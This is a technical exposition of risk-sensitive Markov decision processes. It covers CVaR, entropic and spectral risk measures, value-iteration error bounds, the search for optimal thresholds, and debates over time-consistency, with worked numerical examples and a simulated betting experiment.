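Each period now has its own cost, and the operator is a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to the correct solution from any bounded starting function. Their learning algorithm uses this version.

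| Result | Costs | State | How to recognise the right solution | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Glauner, Theorem 5.1 | Non-negative, possibly unbounded | (x, s, t) | Smallest solution that is at least g(s) | Rises to the solution, with no guaranteed speed |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Theorem 3 | Bounded, with β < 1 | (x, s, t) | Only solution between two bounds | Converges from below and above |
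| Bäuerle and Ott, Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 | Between 0 and C̄, with β < 1 | (x, z) | Only solution with the right form for negative and large z | Error shrinks by a factor of β per round |

### When to stop iterating

When costs are bounded, the agent can run value iteration twice, once from the lower bound and once from the upper bound. After n rounds, the lower result is the value if every later cost were as low as possible, and the upper result is the value if they were all as high as possible. The true value lies in between, so the agent can stop when the two results are close enough. If the agent takes the n decisions that produced the upper result and then acts in any way, its expected disutility is guaranteed to be no higher than that result.

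For CVaR, the two starting functions are (−z)⁺ and (C̄/(1 − β) − z)⁺. They differ by at most C̄/(1 − β), and each round multiplies the largest possible gap by β. Bäuerle and Ott state the corresponding truncation bound. If Wₙ counts only the costs of periods 0 to n, then

Wₙ ≤ W ≤ Wₙ + βⁿ⁺¹ · C̄/(1 − β).

With C̄ = 1, keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires 66 costs (n = 65) when β = 0.9 and 917 costs when β = 0.99.

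Truncation lowers the CVaR by at most 0.01 at any level α, because the omitted costs add between 0 and 0.01 to every possible total. The same 66 costs are therefore enough at every level. Other errors in W, such as those from rounding z to a grid, can be amplified because the outer problem divides W by 1 − α. An error of 0.01 in W could become 0.01/(1 − α) in the CVaR, or 0.2 at level 0.95.

Comparing the two results can also show that iteration can stop earlier than the general bound implies. Suppose the system is in a state with no further costs and z = 1, and let C̄ = 1 and β = 0.9 as before. The lower result is always 0, and the upper result after n rounds is (10 · 0.9ⁿ − 1)⁺, which reaches 0 at n = 22. The general bound on the error is still 0.98 after 22 rounds.

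For entropic risk, *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* bounds the gap after n rounds by 2βⁿK/(1 − β), where K is the largest absolute cost. With K = 1 and β = 0.9, the gap is below 0.01 after 73 rounds, however risk-averse the agent is.

### How the agent decides late in the process

After many periods t is small, and the remaining cost R can change the total only slightly. If g is smooth, one can expand

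E[g(s + tR)] = g(s) + t · g′(s) · E[R] + ½t² · g″(s) · E[R²] + …

The first term is the same for all actions. Dividing the rest by t · g′(s) leaves E[R] plus a term proportional to t, so the agent comes closer to minimising the expected cost as t shrinks. Moghimi and colleagues prove a version of this for bounded rewards and a twice continuously differentiable utility function with a positive slope. Under these conditions, the agent's action values converge uniformly to the risk-neutral ones.

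An agent with a strictly convex g prefers a sure cost of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10 at every date, although the preference weakens over time. Its behaviour is therefore not risk-neutral when options have equal mean costs.

The condition on the slope also matters. Suppose g(y) = y², which has slope 0 at y = 0, and the final choice is between a sure cost of 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10. With no accumulated cost, the agent compares 36t² with 50t² and chooses the sure cost, however small t is. With s = 1, it gambles when t is below 1/7.

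For CVaR, the function (y − q)⁺ has a kink, and the agent's late behaviour depends on the remaining threshold z. When z is negative, the agent is risk-neutral and stays so, because the next threshold, (z − c)/β, is also negative. In this region W(x, z) = V(x) − z, and the equation for W reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation in the original state. When z is at least C̄/(1 − β), the agent is indifferent between actions and stays so, because the next threshold is also at least C̄/(1 − β), even after the largest possible cost.

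Between these two regions, z can stay constant for ever. Let β = 0.9, and suppose that in every period the agent chooses between a sure cost of 0.5 and a gamble that costs 0 or 0.9 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent always gambles, because the gamble has the lower mean cost, 0.45. An agent that minimises CVaR at level 3/4 always chooses the sure cost, which gives a total discounted cost of 5.

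Now suppose it gambles repeatedly. CVaR is at least the average over any quarter of the outcomes, including the quarter in which the first two gambles both lose. In the money of the second gamble's period, these two losses raise the total by at least 0.4 + 0.4/0.9, or about 0.84. All later gambles together save at most 0.45 on average. The CVaR is therefore above 5. (A policy that may stop after one gamble fails for the same reason.)

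The best threshold is 5, and under the safe policy the next remaining threshold is again (5 − 0.5)/0.9 = 5. The agent rejects the gamble in every period, despite its lower expected cost, and never becomes risk-neutral. Its policy is still stationary and depends only on the original state.

### Ultimate stationarity under entropic risk

With entropic risk, the agent behaves in period n as if its risk aversion were γβⁿ, which tends to 0. Jaquette (1976) proved that with finitely many states, some optimal policy is ultimately stationary. Such a policy depends only on the state and the date, and from some date on, only on the state. In his prevention example, the agent changes its action only once.

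*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* gives a new proof for finitely many states and actions. Its authors could not reconstruct several steps of Jaquette's argument and found that one of its inequalities was false as stated. The new proof first shows that a single stationary policy is optimal for all γ between 0 and some positive γ*.

There are only finitely many stationary policies, and for each of them E[exp(γC)] is an analytic function of γ, meaning that a power series represents it. Two such functions either coincide or cross only finitely often on a closed interval. Close enough to γ = 0 there are no crossings, so the ranking of the stationary policies is fixed and one of them is best. One can then use the same argument to rule out policies that deviate from this best policy in the first period only, and extend the result one period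 at a time to all Markov policies.

The theorem follows because γβⁿ eventually drops below γ* and stays there. From then on the agent can use the stationary policy, and it computes its earlier decisions by backward induction. Since the stationary policy is also optimal at γ = 0, it minimises the expected cost. If several policies do so, those with the smallest variance have the lowest entropic risk for small γ, because entropic risk expands as the mean plus γ/2 times the variance.

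The switch date grows only with the logarithm of γ. With β = 0.9, an agent that is ten times as risk-averse needs about 22 more periods before its risk aversion falls below γ*.

With infinitely many states, there may be no such date. Suppose that β = 1/2 and γ = 2, and that the system moves in the first step to a random state k = 1, 2, 3, … and stays there. In each period from period 1 on, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 1 and a gamble that costs 0 or 2 − 2 · (1/2)ᵏ with equal probability. The gamble has a slightly lower mean cost, but the difference shrinks as k grows. In state k, the agent takes the sure cost before period k and gambles from period k on. Its choice therefore eventually stops changing in each state, but there is no date by which this has happened in all states.

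### Switching to a risk-neutral policy

If late decisions are almost risk-neutral, the agent can simplify its task by making them exactly risk-neutral. Moghimi and colleagues study a scheme that follows the risk-sensitive objective up to a period T and a stationary risk-neutral policy afterwards. The agent first computes the risk-neutral policy and the distribution of its total, then works backwards from T. They intend the scheme for analysis rather than practical use.

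For entropic risk, they prove that the resulting policy is worse than the optimal one by at most

γΔ²D²/8,

where Δ is the width of the range of costs in one period and D is the sum of all discount weights from period T on. One can obtain this bound from Hoeffding's lemma, by which the entropic risk of a cost that varies within an interval of width w exceeds its mean by at most γw²/8. The discounted cost after T varies within a width of ΔD. The risk-neutral policy has the lowest mean, and no policy has an entropic risk below its own mean, so switching loses at most γΔ²D²/8 in the tail. The loss at the start is no larger, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the entropic risk.

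With exponential discounting, D = βᵀ/(1 − β). For γ = 1, Δ = 1 and β = 0.9, the bound falls below 0.01 at T = 34, about half the 66 periods that truncation required. The bound is proportional to D², whereas the truncation bound is proportional to D. This faster rate does not always hold for a CVaR agent. In the example where the agent always plays safe, switching to the gamble from period T on raises its CVaR by at least 0.35 · 0.9ᵀ, which is proportional to D.

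The result also covers other discount functions if their weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kn) have an infinite sum, so even a constant cost would add up to infinity. Moghimi and colleagues mention the weights (1 + kn)⁻ᵇ with b > 1, whose sum is finite. From period T on, they hold the one-period discount factor at its period-T value, which makes the discounting exponential from then on.

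This last step makes the sum finite for ordinary hyperbolic weights, but it does not make the bound small. With k = 1, the weight in period T is 1/(T + 1) and each later weight is (T + 1)/(T + 2) times the one before it, so D = (T + 2)/(T + 1). Since D is above 1 for every T, the bound stays above γΔ²/8 however late the agent switches.

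## Choosing the threshold or disutility function

An agent with a fixed disutility function, or with a fixed budget for its total cost, only has to solve the inner problem. An agent that minimises CVaR or a spectral risk measure must also solve the outer problem of finding the threshold q or the function g that gives the lowest risk. This is a search over one number for CVaR and over functions for most spectral risk measures. Either search can have several local minima, so local descent may miss the lowest risk.

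### The outer problem for CVaR

Let w(q) be the lowest expected excess over q that any policy achieves from the initial state. The agent minimises

h(q) = q + w(q)/(1 − α).

In the two-cost example at level 1/2, the agent solves each branch for a given q, averages the two results to get w(q), then doubles w(q) and adds q.

| Threshold q | Best choice after a first cost of 0 | Best choice after a first cost of 4 | w(q) | h(q) |
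|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky | Risky | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1 | Either | Risky | 3.75 | 8.5 |
| 2 | Safe | Risky | 2.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Risky | 1.75 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Risky | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Either | Either | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | Either | Safe | 0.5 | 7 |
| 7 | Either | Safe | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | Either | Safe | 0 | 8 |

Between these values, h is linear. It falls from 9 to 6.5, stays there from q = 3 to q = 4, rises to 7, stays at 7 from q = 5 to q = 7, and keeps rising after that. The minimum, 6.5, is the CVaR of the best policy.

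For any single policy, q + E[(C − q)⁺]/(1 − α) is convex in q. But h is the minimum of these functions over all policies, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. In the example, the slope of h drops at the two points where the agent changes its choice. At q = 1, the agent switches from risky to safe after a first cost of 0, and the slope goes from −1/2 to −1. At q = 5, it makes the same switch after a first cost of 4, and the slope goes from 1/2 to 0.

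A local search that starts at q = 6 therefore makes no progress, because small steps in either direction leave h at 7. The agent keeps choosing the safe action after a first cost of 4. At level 0.55, the plateau becomes a proper local minimum. There, h is 7.22 at q = 5 and falls to 7 at q = 7, while its lowest value is 6.78, at q = 4.

### A search that cannot miss the minimum

The agent only needs to search for the threshold between 0 and the largest possible total cost, which is at most C̄/(1 − β) over an infinite horizon with costs up to C̄. For negative q, w(q) is the lowest expected cost minus q, so h has slope −α/(1 − α). Above the largest total, w(q) is zero and h(q) = q. Since h is continuous, it attains its minimum on this interval. Bäuerle and Ott conclude that a best threshold exists, and that any policy that solves the inner problem for that threshold is optimal for CVaR.

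The agent can often shorten the interval. Because w(q) is never negative, h(q) is at least q. If q is above the CVaR of a known policy, h(q) is too, so that q cannot improve on the policy. In the example, always playing safe has a CVaR of 7, so the agent can ignore every q above 7.

Ott (2010), in *A Markov Decision Model for a Surveillance Application*, proves that h cannot change too fast. When q changes by some amount, w(q) changes by at most the same amount, so h changes by at most

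1 + 1/(1 − α) = (2 − α)/(1 − α)

times as much. This Lipschitz constant is 3 at level 1/2 and 21 at level 0.95. Each evaluation of h then gives a lower bound on h at nearby thresholds, and the agent can discard a stretch of the interval once the bound there exceeds the best value found so far. Bäuerle and Ott recommend "a suitable bisection procedure" on this basis. It has to keep every stretch that the bounds do not exclude, because comparing neighbouring values says nothing about a non-convex function further away.

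Because w never increases in q, the slope of h is between −α/(1 − α) and 1, which sharpens the bound. At level 1/2, suppose the agent has found h(0) = 9 and h(6) = 7. Moving right from 0, h falls by at most 1 per unit, so h(q) is at least 9 − q. The same limit applies moving left from 6, so h(q) is at least q + 1. Both bounds equal 5 at q = 4, and this is the lowest value h could take between 0 and 6. The agent evaluates h at q = 4 and finds 6.5, so it has left the plateau.

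The upper limit of 1 on the slope also makes a plain grid search cheap. If the agent rounds the best threshold up to the next grid point, h rises by at most the distance between grid points, whatever the level α. With a largest total of 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, 100 thresholds are enough. The symmetric constant of 21 would ask for about 1,050 at level 0.95. (The same rounding works for every optimized certainty equivalent, since the expected value of ℓ(C − η) never increases in the reserve η.)

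Bäuerle and Ott count one MDP for each evaluation of h, which is correct if the agent computes only the values it needs for one starting threshold. But solving for all remaining thresholds z gives w(q) for every q.

### Which thresholds can be optimal

Ott points out that if only finitely many costs are possible, the agent can restrict the search to totals that can occur. This works because the Value-at-Risk of an optimal policy is always a best threshold, and with finitely many outcomes the Value-at-Risk is one of them. In the two-cost example, the possible totals are 0, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so six evaluations are enough. A grid is the better choice when discounting makes almost every cost history produce a different total.

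The best threshold is the Value-at-Risk of the policy with the lowest CVaR, which need not be the lowest Value-at-Risk available. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with a single choice between a sure cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 2. At level 1/2, the CVaR is 0.5 for the sure cost and 2 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure cost and its threshold is 0.5. The gamble has a lower Value-at-Risk, 0, so an agent that set its threshold by first minimising Value-at-Risk would start from the wrong policy.

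A best threshold can also leave many decisions undetermined. Ott simulated a problem with three states, three actions and two decisions. From one initial state, two policies achieved the lowest CVaR at level 0.95, which was 2.40. At level 0.1, where CVaR is close to the mean, the first had a CVaR of 0.95 and the second 1.75. The second policy was designed to choose higher-cost actions whenever the total would still stay below the threshold. The best threshold rose with α in this problem, and a higher threshold leaves more room for such waste. If this difference matters, the agent can add a small weight on the mean to its objective, which still requires only one threshold.

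### A casino experiment

Bäuerle and Ott computed the best thresholds for a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games. Before each game, the gambler bets any whole amount up to the current capital, winning that amount with probability 0.8 or losing it with probability 0.2. There is no discounting. To keep costs non-negative, they subtracted the winnings in each game from 80, the largest possible gain in any game.

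They first solved the inner problem by backward induction for every level of capital and every threshold, then minimised h for twelve values of α. The functions h were piecewise linear and in general not convex. The best threshold rose with α. Since the threshold is a cost, this means a more cautious gambler worries only about lower levels of final capital.

For each of the twelve policies, Bäuerle and Ott simulated 100,000 rounds of five games. The table gives the average final capital in the worst 1 − α share of the rounds, for six of the policies and six levels of α. Higher numbers are better, and the best in each column is in bold.

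| Policy optimal at level | α = 0.123 | α = 0.2845 | α = 0.492 | α = 0.7455 | α = 0.876 | α = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.123 (bets everything) | **36.91** | 9.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2845 | 19.35 | **16.72** | 11.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.492 | 17.65 | 15.99 | **12.31** | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7455 | 9.23 | 9.06 | 8.68 | **7.36** | 4.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.876 | 6.82 | 6.78 | 6.68 | 6.37 | **5.70** | 2.16 |
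| 0.975 (never bets) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

Each policy comes out best at the level for which Bäuerle and Ott computed it. At α = 0.123 the gambler stakes the whole capital every time, as a risk-neutral gambler would. This ends with 160 if all five games go well, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and with nothing otherwise. The mean is 52.4, but the gambler is ruined in two rounds out of three, so the average over the worst half is zero. (The exact value for the first entry is 37.3, so the simulation error is around 0.4 there.)

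The table also shows the trade-off in choosing a more cautious policy. Moving from the policy for level 0.492 to that for level 0.7455 roughly halves the first entry, from 17.65 to 9.23, but raises the average of the worst quarter from 0.67 to 7.36. At α = 0.975 the gambler refuses every bet, even though each has a large positive expected gain.

### Objectives with a few parameters

CVaR needs one threshold because its formula has one free number. Chávez and Li treat the outer problem for any risk measure of the form

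min over θ of E[f_θ(C)],

where θ is a short list of numbers. For each θ the agent solves the extended problem, and it then keeps the best θ. They assume that θ lies in a bounded set and that f_θ changes at most in proportion to θ. These conditions play the same part as the search interval and the Lipschitz constant for CVaR, since they ensure that a fine enough grid comes close to the minimum.

Their main examples concern an agent that distrusts its probabilities. It minimises the worst expected cost over all probability laws that lie within a distance r of the assumed one. This definition contains a maximum, which does not combine well with dynamic programming, but duality turns it into a minimum over two numbers. If relative entropy measures the distance, one can solve for one of the two numbers directly, and what remains is

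min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ · ln E[exp(C/λ)] }.

The second term is the entropic risk with risk aversion γ = 1/λ. The outer problem therefore selects a degree of risk aversion, and the inner problem can be solved without tracking the accumulated cost s. Near λ = 0 the exponential grows without limit and the Lipschitz condition fails. Chávez and Li handle such cases by restricting the range of the parameters. For relative entropy, this restriction adds little error, because entropic risk falls as λ grows and rounding λ up by d therefore raises the objective by at most dr. Values of λ above ĉ/r, where ĉ is the largest possible total, cannot improve the objective. With ĉ = 10, a permitted error of 0.1 again requires 100 evaluations.

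Mixtures of CVaRs are harder, because each level brings its own threshold. With levels α₁ to α_K and weights μ₁ to μ_K, the agent minimises

Σ μ_k · { q_k + E[(C − q_k)⁺]/(1 − α_k) }

over the policy and all K thresholds. A higher level never has a lower threshold, which rules out many combinations, but 100 candidate values and five levels still leave about 92 million. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, note that such a search would in theory find the optimum for a spectral risk measure, and reject it as impractical.

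### A best function exists

If the weight φ of a spectral risk measure rises continuously, no finite number of thresholds is enough, so the agent has to search over functions g. For a given policy, the best g has slope φ(F(x)), where F is the distribution function of the total cost, but the agent needs g to find the policy. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that an overall optimal g exists if φ is bounded and the continuity and compactness conditions of the inner problem hold.

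They begin by discarding functions that cannot be best for any policy worth considering. The slope φ(F(x)) never exceeds φ(1), the weight on the very worst outcomes, so only functions with a slope of at most φ(1) matter. Such functions can also be non-negative, because the costs are. Finally, if some policy has a spectral risk of ρ̄, the agent can ignore all policies with a higher risk, and the remaining candidates satisfy

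g(x) ≤ ρ̄ + φ(1) · x⁺.

The common bound on the slope makes this set compact. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to another candidate, uniformly on each bounded interval. Without the bound, increasingly steep functions could converge to a function with a jump, which is outside the set. The proof therefore requires φ to be bounded.

The last step is to show that the objective does not jump upwards in the limit. Bäuerle and Glauner show that if a sequence of candidates gₖ converges to g, the inner value for g is no higher than the limit of the inner values for gₖ. At the last period, this follows from the convergence of the functions. They then work backwards, using Fatou's lemma for the expectation and the compactness of the action sets for the minimum. Over an infinite horizon, the inner value is the limit of the increasing finite-horizon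 values, and this limit preserves the property. The other part of the objective is the integral of the conjugate g*. Each value of g* is a supremum of expressions xy − g(x), which are continuous in g, so it has the same property.

The objective is therefore lower semicontinuous on a compact set, so it attains its minimum. The agent can follow the policy that is optimal for the minimising g. The proof does not give a method for finding this g or establish whether it is unique.

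### Approximating g by straight pieces

To compute a solution, Bäuerle and Glauner assume that costs are bounded, so the total lies between 0 and some number ĉ. An optimal g is then constant below 0 and has slope φ(1) above ĉ, so only its shape in between is unknown. They consider functions that are linear between m equally spaced points on this interval. Each function is determined by its values at these points, which must give slopes that never decrease and lie between 0 and φ(1). The integral of the conjugate reduces to a sum of areas under φ.

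Replacing g by its piecewise-linear version changes it by at most φ(1)ĉ/(m − 1), the largest amount by which g can rise between two points. This error can enter twice, through the inner value and through the conjugate. Bäuerle and Glauner therefore bound the error in the minimal risk by

2φ(1)ĉ/(m − 1).

For a permitted error of ε, it suffices to take m equal to 2φ(1)ĉ/ε, rounded up, plus 1.

The required number of points depends strongly on how much weight the worst outcomes get. CVaR at level 0.95 puts all its weight on the worst twentieth of outcomes, so φ(1) = 20. With ĉ = 10 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 4,001 points. Choosing φ(u) = 2u yields the expected value of the larger of two independent draws of the cost. In that case φ(1) = 2, and the formula gives 401 points for the same ĉ and error.

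These numbers are larger than necessary. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never lies below the graph, so the approximation raises the inner value and lowers the conjugate. The two errors therefore have opposite signs. The gap between the line and the graph is at most a quarter of φ(1)ĉ/(m − 1). Together these facts reduce the bound by a factor of eight, so 501 points are enough in the first case.

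Even so, the agent must search over hundreds of numbers, and the objective is not convex in them. For each candidate, it must solve the inner problem on the extended state (x, s, t). Bäuerle and Glauner suggest simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum. The error bound covers the error from approximating g by a piecewise linear function, but not the error from stopping at a poor local minimum. For CVaR, there is no reason to search over functions, because testing 100 thresholds guarantees the same accuracy.

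### Updating g from the distribution of the total

Moghimi and Ku avoid the search by using the known formula for the best g. Their method belongs to distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the mean. In terms of costs, it alternates between two steps:

1. With g fixed, find a policy that minimises the expected disutility, and learn the distribution of its total cost.
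2. With the policy fixed, replace g by the function that is best for this distribution.

The second step requires no optimisation. If the program represents the distribution by N equally likely values, the new g is piecewise linear with a kink at each value, and at the i-th smallest value its slope rises from φ((i − 1)/N) to φ(i/N). The second paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), uses N = 50. The kinks lie at likely values of the total cost, whereas Bäuerle and Glauner spread their points evenly over all possible totals.

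Neither step can make things worse. Let C be the total cost under the old policy, C′ the total under the new one, and g the function that is best for C. For this g the integral of the conjugate is zero, so E[g(C)] equals the spectral risk of C. The new policy is optimal for g, so E[g(C′)] is no higher. Updating g once more can only lower the value again, and the result is the spectral risk of C′. Hence

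ρ_φ(C′) ≤ E[g(C′)] ≤ E[g(C)] = ρ_φ(C).

The risk never rises from one round to the next and is bounded below, so it converges. Moghimi and Ku prove this in *Beyond CVaR* and state that the limit is only a bound on the optimal value. For costs, it is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk.

The limit can be too high, as the two-cost example shows. The method applies to CVaR because CVaR is a spectral risk measure, and the second step sets the threshold to the Value-at-Risk of the current policy. At level 0.55, the policy that always plays safe has a total cost of 3 or 7 with equal probability, so its Value-at-Risk and CVaR are both 7. If the agent starts with this policy, the threshold is 7. After a first cost of 4, the safe choice then has no excess, while the gamble has an expected excess of 1. The agent therefore continues to play safe there, and its CVaR stays at 7. If it starts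 with a threshold of 3 instead, it finds the best policy in the first round, with a CVaR of 6.78.

At level 1/2, every threshold from 3 to 7 is equally good for the policy that always plays safe, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking convention. An agent that picks 3, the Value-at-Risk as defined earlier, reaches the optimum in the next round, while one that picks 6 stays on the plateau.

The second paper extends the method to policies that a program improves by adjusting their parameters in small steps. Moghimi and Ku prove that the risk again never rises from one round to the next, and that the gradient of the objective comes arbitrarily close to zero. The gradient can also be zero at a local minimum, so this does not guarantee a global optimum either. The proof assumes that the program finishes solving the inner problem before it updates g, but in their experiments it updates g every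 500 steps, usually long before the policy has settled.

*Beyond CVaR* gives some evidence on how often the method gets stuck in practice, because it includes a comparison with a CVaR method by Bellemare and co-authors (2023) that searches over all starting thresholds. The task was to trade an asset whose price tends to return to its mean. When both programs minimised the risk in the worst half of the outcomes, the average profit there was 0.27 with the closed-form update and 0.28 with the full search. In the worst fifth, the average losses were 0.21 and 0.27. Results across repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04, so Moghimi and Ku found no sign that the local search did worse in this task. For other problems, an agent can repeat the procedure from several initial functions and keep the best result, which makes a poor result less likely but still possible.

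## Following the policy over time, and what happens if the problem is solved again

Once the agent has chosen a threshold q or a disutility function g, it can stop optimising and keep that choice until the end. It records its costs and looks up each action in the rule that solves the inner problem. It no longer needs the level α, which only the outer problem uses. An agent that later solves the CVaR problem again at level α can end up with a higher risk than it planned for, and researchers disagree about whether this is a defect of CVaR.

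### Carrying out the plan

For a general g, the agent starts in the extended state (x₀, 0, 1). After each cost c it replaces s by s + t·c and t by βt, observes the new state x, and takes the action that the rule assigns to the new triple. For CVaR it can track the remaining threshold z instead, starting at q and replacing z by (z − c)/β. With β = 0.9, q = 10 and costs of 1, 3 and 2, the record looks like this:

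| Latest cost | Accumulated cost s | Discount weight t | Remaining threshold z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.81 | 7.78 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 0.729 | 6.42 |

The agent subtracts each cost from the remaining threshold, then scales the rest up by a factor of 1/β because later costs count for less. The threshold is still 10 after the first cost, since the scaling exactly offsets the subtraction.

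Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write the policy in a similar way for every optimized certainty equivalent. In terms of costs, they start the accumulated cost at −η instead of 0, where η is the reserve. The same decision rule then applies for every reserve, and the outer problem only determines the initial accumulated cost.

The agent must know each cost before its next decision, but it doesn't need to remember how the cost came about. If it discovers partway through that its probabilities were wrong, it can compute a new rule for the same g and continue from its current s and t.

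### Solving the problem again

In the two-cost example, the agent plans to play safe after a first cost of 0 and gamble after a first cost of 4, which gives a CVaR of 6.5 at level 1/2. If it solves the CVaR problem again at the same level after incurring the first cost, counting only the remaining cost, playing safe has a certain cost of 6 and gambling has a CVaR of 10. The agent therefore plays safe after either first cost. Measured from the start, this policy has a CVaR of 7.

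The agent departs from its plan because solving the outer problem again gives it a new threshold. With a sure remaining cost of 6, the best remaining threshold is 6. After a first cost of 0 and an original threshold of 3, the agent already had z = 6, so nothing changes. After a first cost of 4, it had z = −2, and the new solution raises z to 6. In terms of total cost, the threshold rises from 3 to 7. If the agent solves only the inner problem again, with z = −2, it gambles as planned.

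Within that branch, the switch looks like an improvement, because it lowers the CVaR of the total from 9 to 7.

Entropic risk has the same issue when costs are discounted. In Jaquette's prevention example, the agent declines prevention in the first round and plans to buy it in every later one. If it solves the problem again at the start of each round, with its original risk aversion (γ = 1) and costs counted in current money, it faces the first-round decision every time and never buys prevention. The entropic risk of its total cost is then about 0.11 higher than planned.

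An agent can avoid both errors by updating its criterion. When it has reached s and t, it should judge the remaining cost R by the disutility function

y ↦ g(s + t·y).

Updating the function means replacing γ with γt for entropic risk and (y − q)⁺ with (y − z)⁺ for CVaR. The agent's original plan remains optimal however often it solves the inner problem again with the updated function.

### Two views of time-consistency

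Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original solution remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again after seeing some outcomes. The two-cost example with CVaR at a fixed level is not time-consistent.

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, starts instead from the principle that an agent's optimal decisions at any point should not depend on scenarios it knows can no longer happen. To make this precise, he gives the agent an objective at each stage that covers only the remaining stages. If a policy is optimal at one stage, its continuation must then be optimal for every later objective.

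Shapiro considers an investor who minimises the CVaR of a portfolio's final result. He treats the threshold as an extra first-stage decision and derives a dynamic programming equation whose value depends on wealth and the threshold. He still concludes that the problem is not time-consistent, because the later decisions depend on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on every scenario that was possible at the start.

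The earlier variant of the two-cost example illustrates his point. After a first cost of 4, the agent gambles if that cost could instead have been 0, and chooses the safe option if it could have been 8.

Shapiro reaches the same conclusion about a sum of separate CVaRs, one for each period's cost, because the agent has to choose all their thresholds at the start. Recursive risk measures satisfy his criterion. He also stresses that an agent can carry out an inconsistent policy, since each decision uses only information available by then.

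Bäuerle and Ott reply that time-consistency has several interpretations, and that CVaR satisfies one of them. Choosing a level corresponds to choosing a threshold, so the agent can fix the threshold instead. Its disutility function is then (y − q)⁺ at the start and (y − z)⁺ later, and at each stage the rest of its policy is optimal for the current function. Its decisions also do not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. With q = 3, for example, it gambles after a first cost of 4 whether the other possible first cost was 0 or 8.

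The two sides apply different objectives at the later stages. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the underlying principle "rather vague" for this reason, because it leaves the choice of later criteria open. (There is also another approach, as *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2016) explains, which demands certain properties of the risk measure itself instead of examining the solutions.)

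Bäuerle and Ott's reply is correct for an agent that cares about the threshold itself. For example, an insurer with capital q may want to minimise its expected loss beyond q. It already knows q, so it has no outer problem to solve. But if a regulator requires a company to minimise CVaR at level 1/2, the company must first find q, and it must consider all scenarios to do so. If the regulator imposes the same requirement again next year, the company may have to abandon its plan. Bäuerle and Ott themselves describe fixing the threshold instead of the level as an approximation.

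The optimal policy in Jaquette's example is not time-consistent among policies that use only the current state, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out in a footnote that it has "some stationarity" on the extended state. The same rule applies at every date, so the agent never needs to revise it. However, the rule is optimal only for the g that the agent started with. If the agent later goes back to its original level or risk aversion and chooses a new g, it may depart from the plan.

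### The level that the plan implies later

An agent that follows its plan keeps the same threshold, but the CVaR level at which its choices are optimal can change. In the two-cost example, the agent starts with level 1/2. After a first cost of 4, it chooses an even chance of 0 or 10 over a sure cost of 6. For α up to 1/2, the gamble's CVaR at level α is 5/(1 − α), which is at most 6 only if α is at most 1/6, so the agent acts as if it had chosen a level of 1/6 or less. After a first cost of 0, it takes the sure cost, which is optimal only at levels of at least 1/6.

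Bäuerle and Ott note that, under some assumptions, there is a level at which the policy of an agent with a fixed threshold is optimal. The threshold itself need not be the best one at any level, though. In the two-cost example, no threshold strictly between 4 and 7 is best at any level, because the outer objective h is always lower at either 4 or 7.

For a given policy, there is a formula for how the level changes. Let y = 1 − α be the tail share, the share of outcomes that CVaR averages, and write CVaR[y] for the CVaR with that tail share. The overall tail contains some share y′(x′) of the outcomes that follow each next state x′. Pflug and Pichler proved that

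CVaR[y](C) = max over y′ of Σ p(x′) · (y′(x′)/y) · CVaR[y′(x′)](C | x′),

where each y′(x′) lies between 0 and 1, and their average Σ p(x′) · y′(x′) equals y. The maximum appears because the worst outcomes have the highest average of any selection of the same total probability.

In the two-cost example, the tail share under the best policy starts at 1/2. If the first cost is 4, the tail share rises to 1 and the agent should then minimise the mean. If the first cost is 0, it falls to 0 and the agent should consider only the worst case.

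### Carrying a risk level instead of the accumulated cost

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used this formula for a rival to the method of Bäuerle and Ott. They add the current tail share to the state and leave out the accumulated cost. Their recursion for the lowest CVaR is

V(x, y) = min over a of { c(x, a) + β · max over y′ of Σ p(x′ | x, a) · (y′(x′)/y) · V(x′, y′(x′)) }.

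The agent starts with tail share y = 1 − α. When it moves to x′, its new tail share is the y′(x′) that attains the maximum. The agent doesn't need s or t, because adding a past cost or multiplying by a discount factor does not change how CVaR ranks the actions at a given tail share.

One can also think of the maximum as an opponent distorting the probabilities to make the expected cost as high as possible. Chow and colleagues interpret CVaR this way, as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget.

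The method was attractive because the tail share always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for every problem, and because a single solution seemed to provide the optimal policy for every level. Many later algorithms used the recursion, and researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

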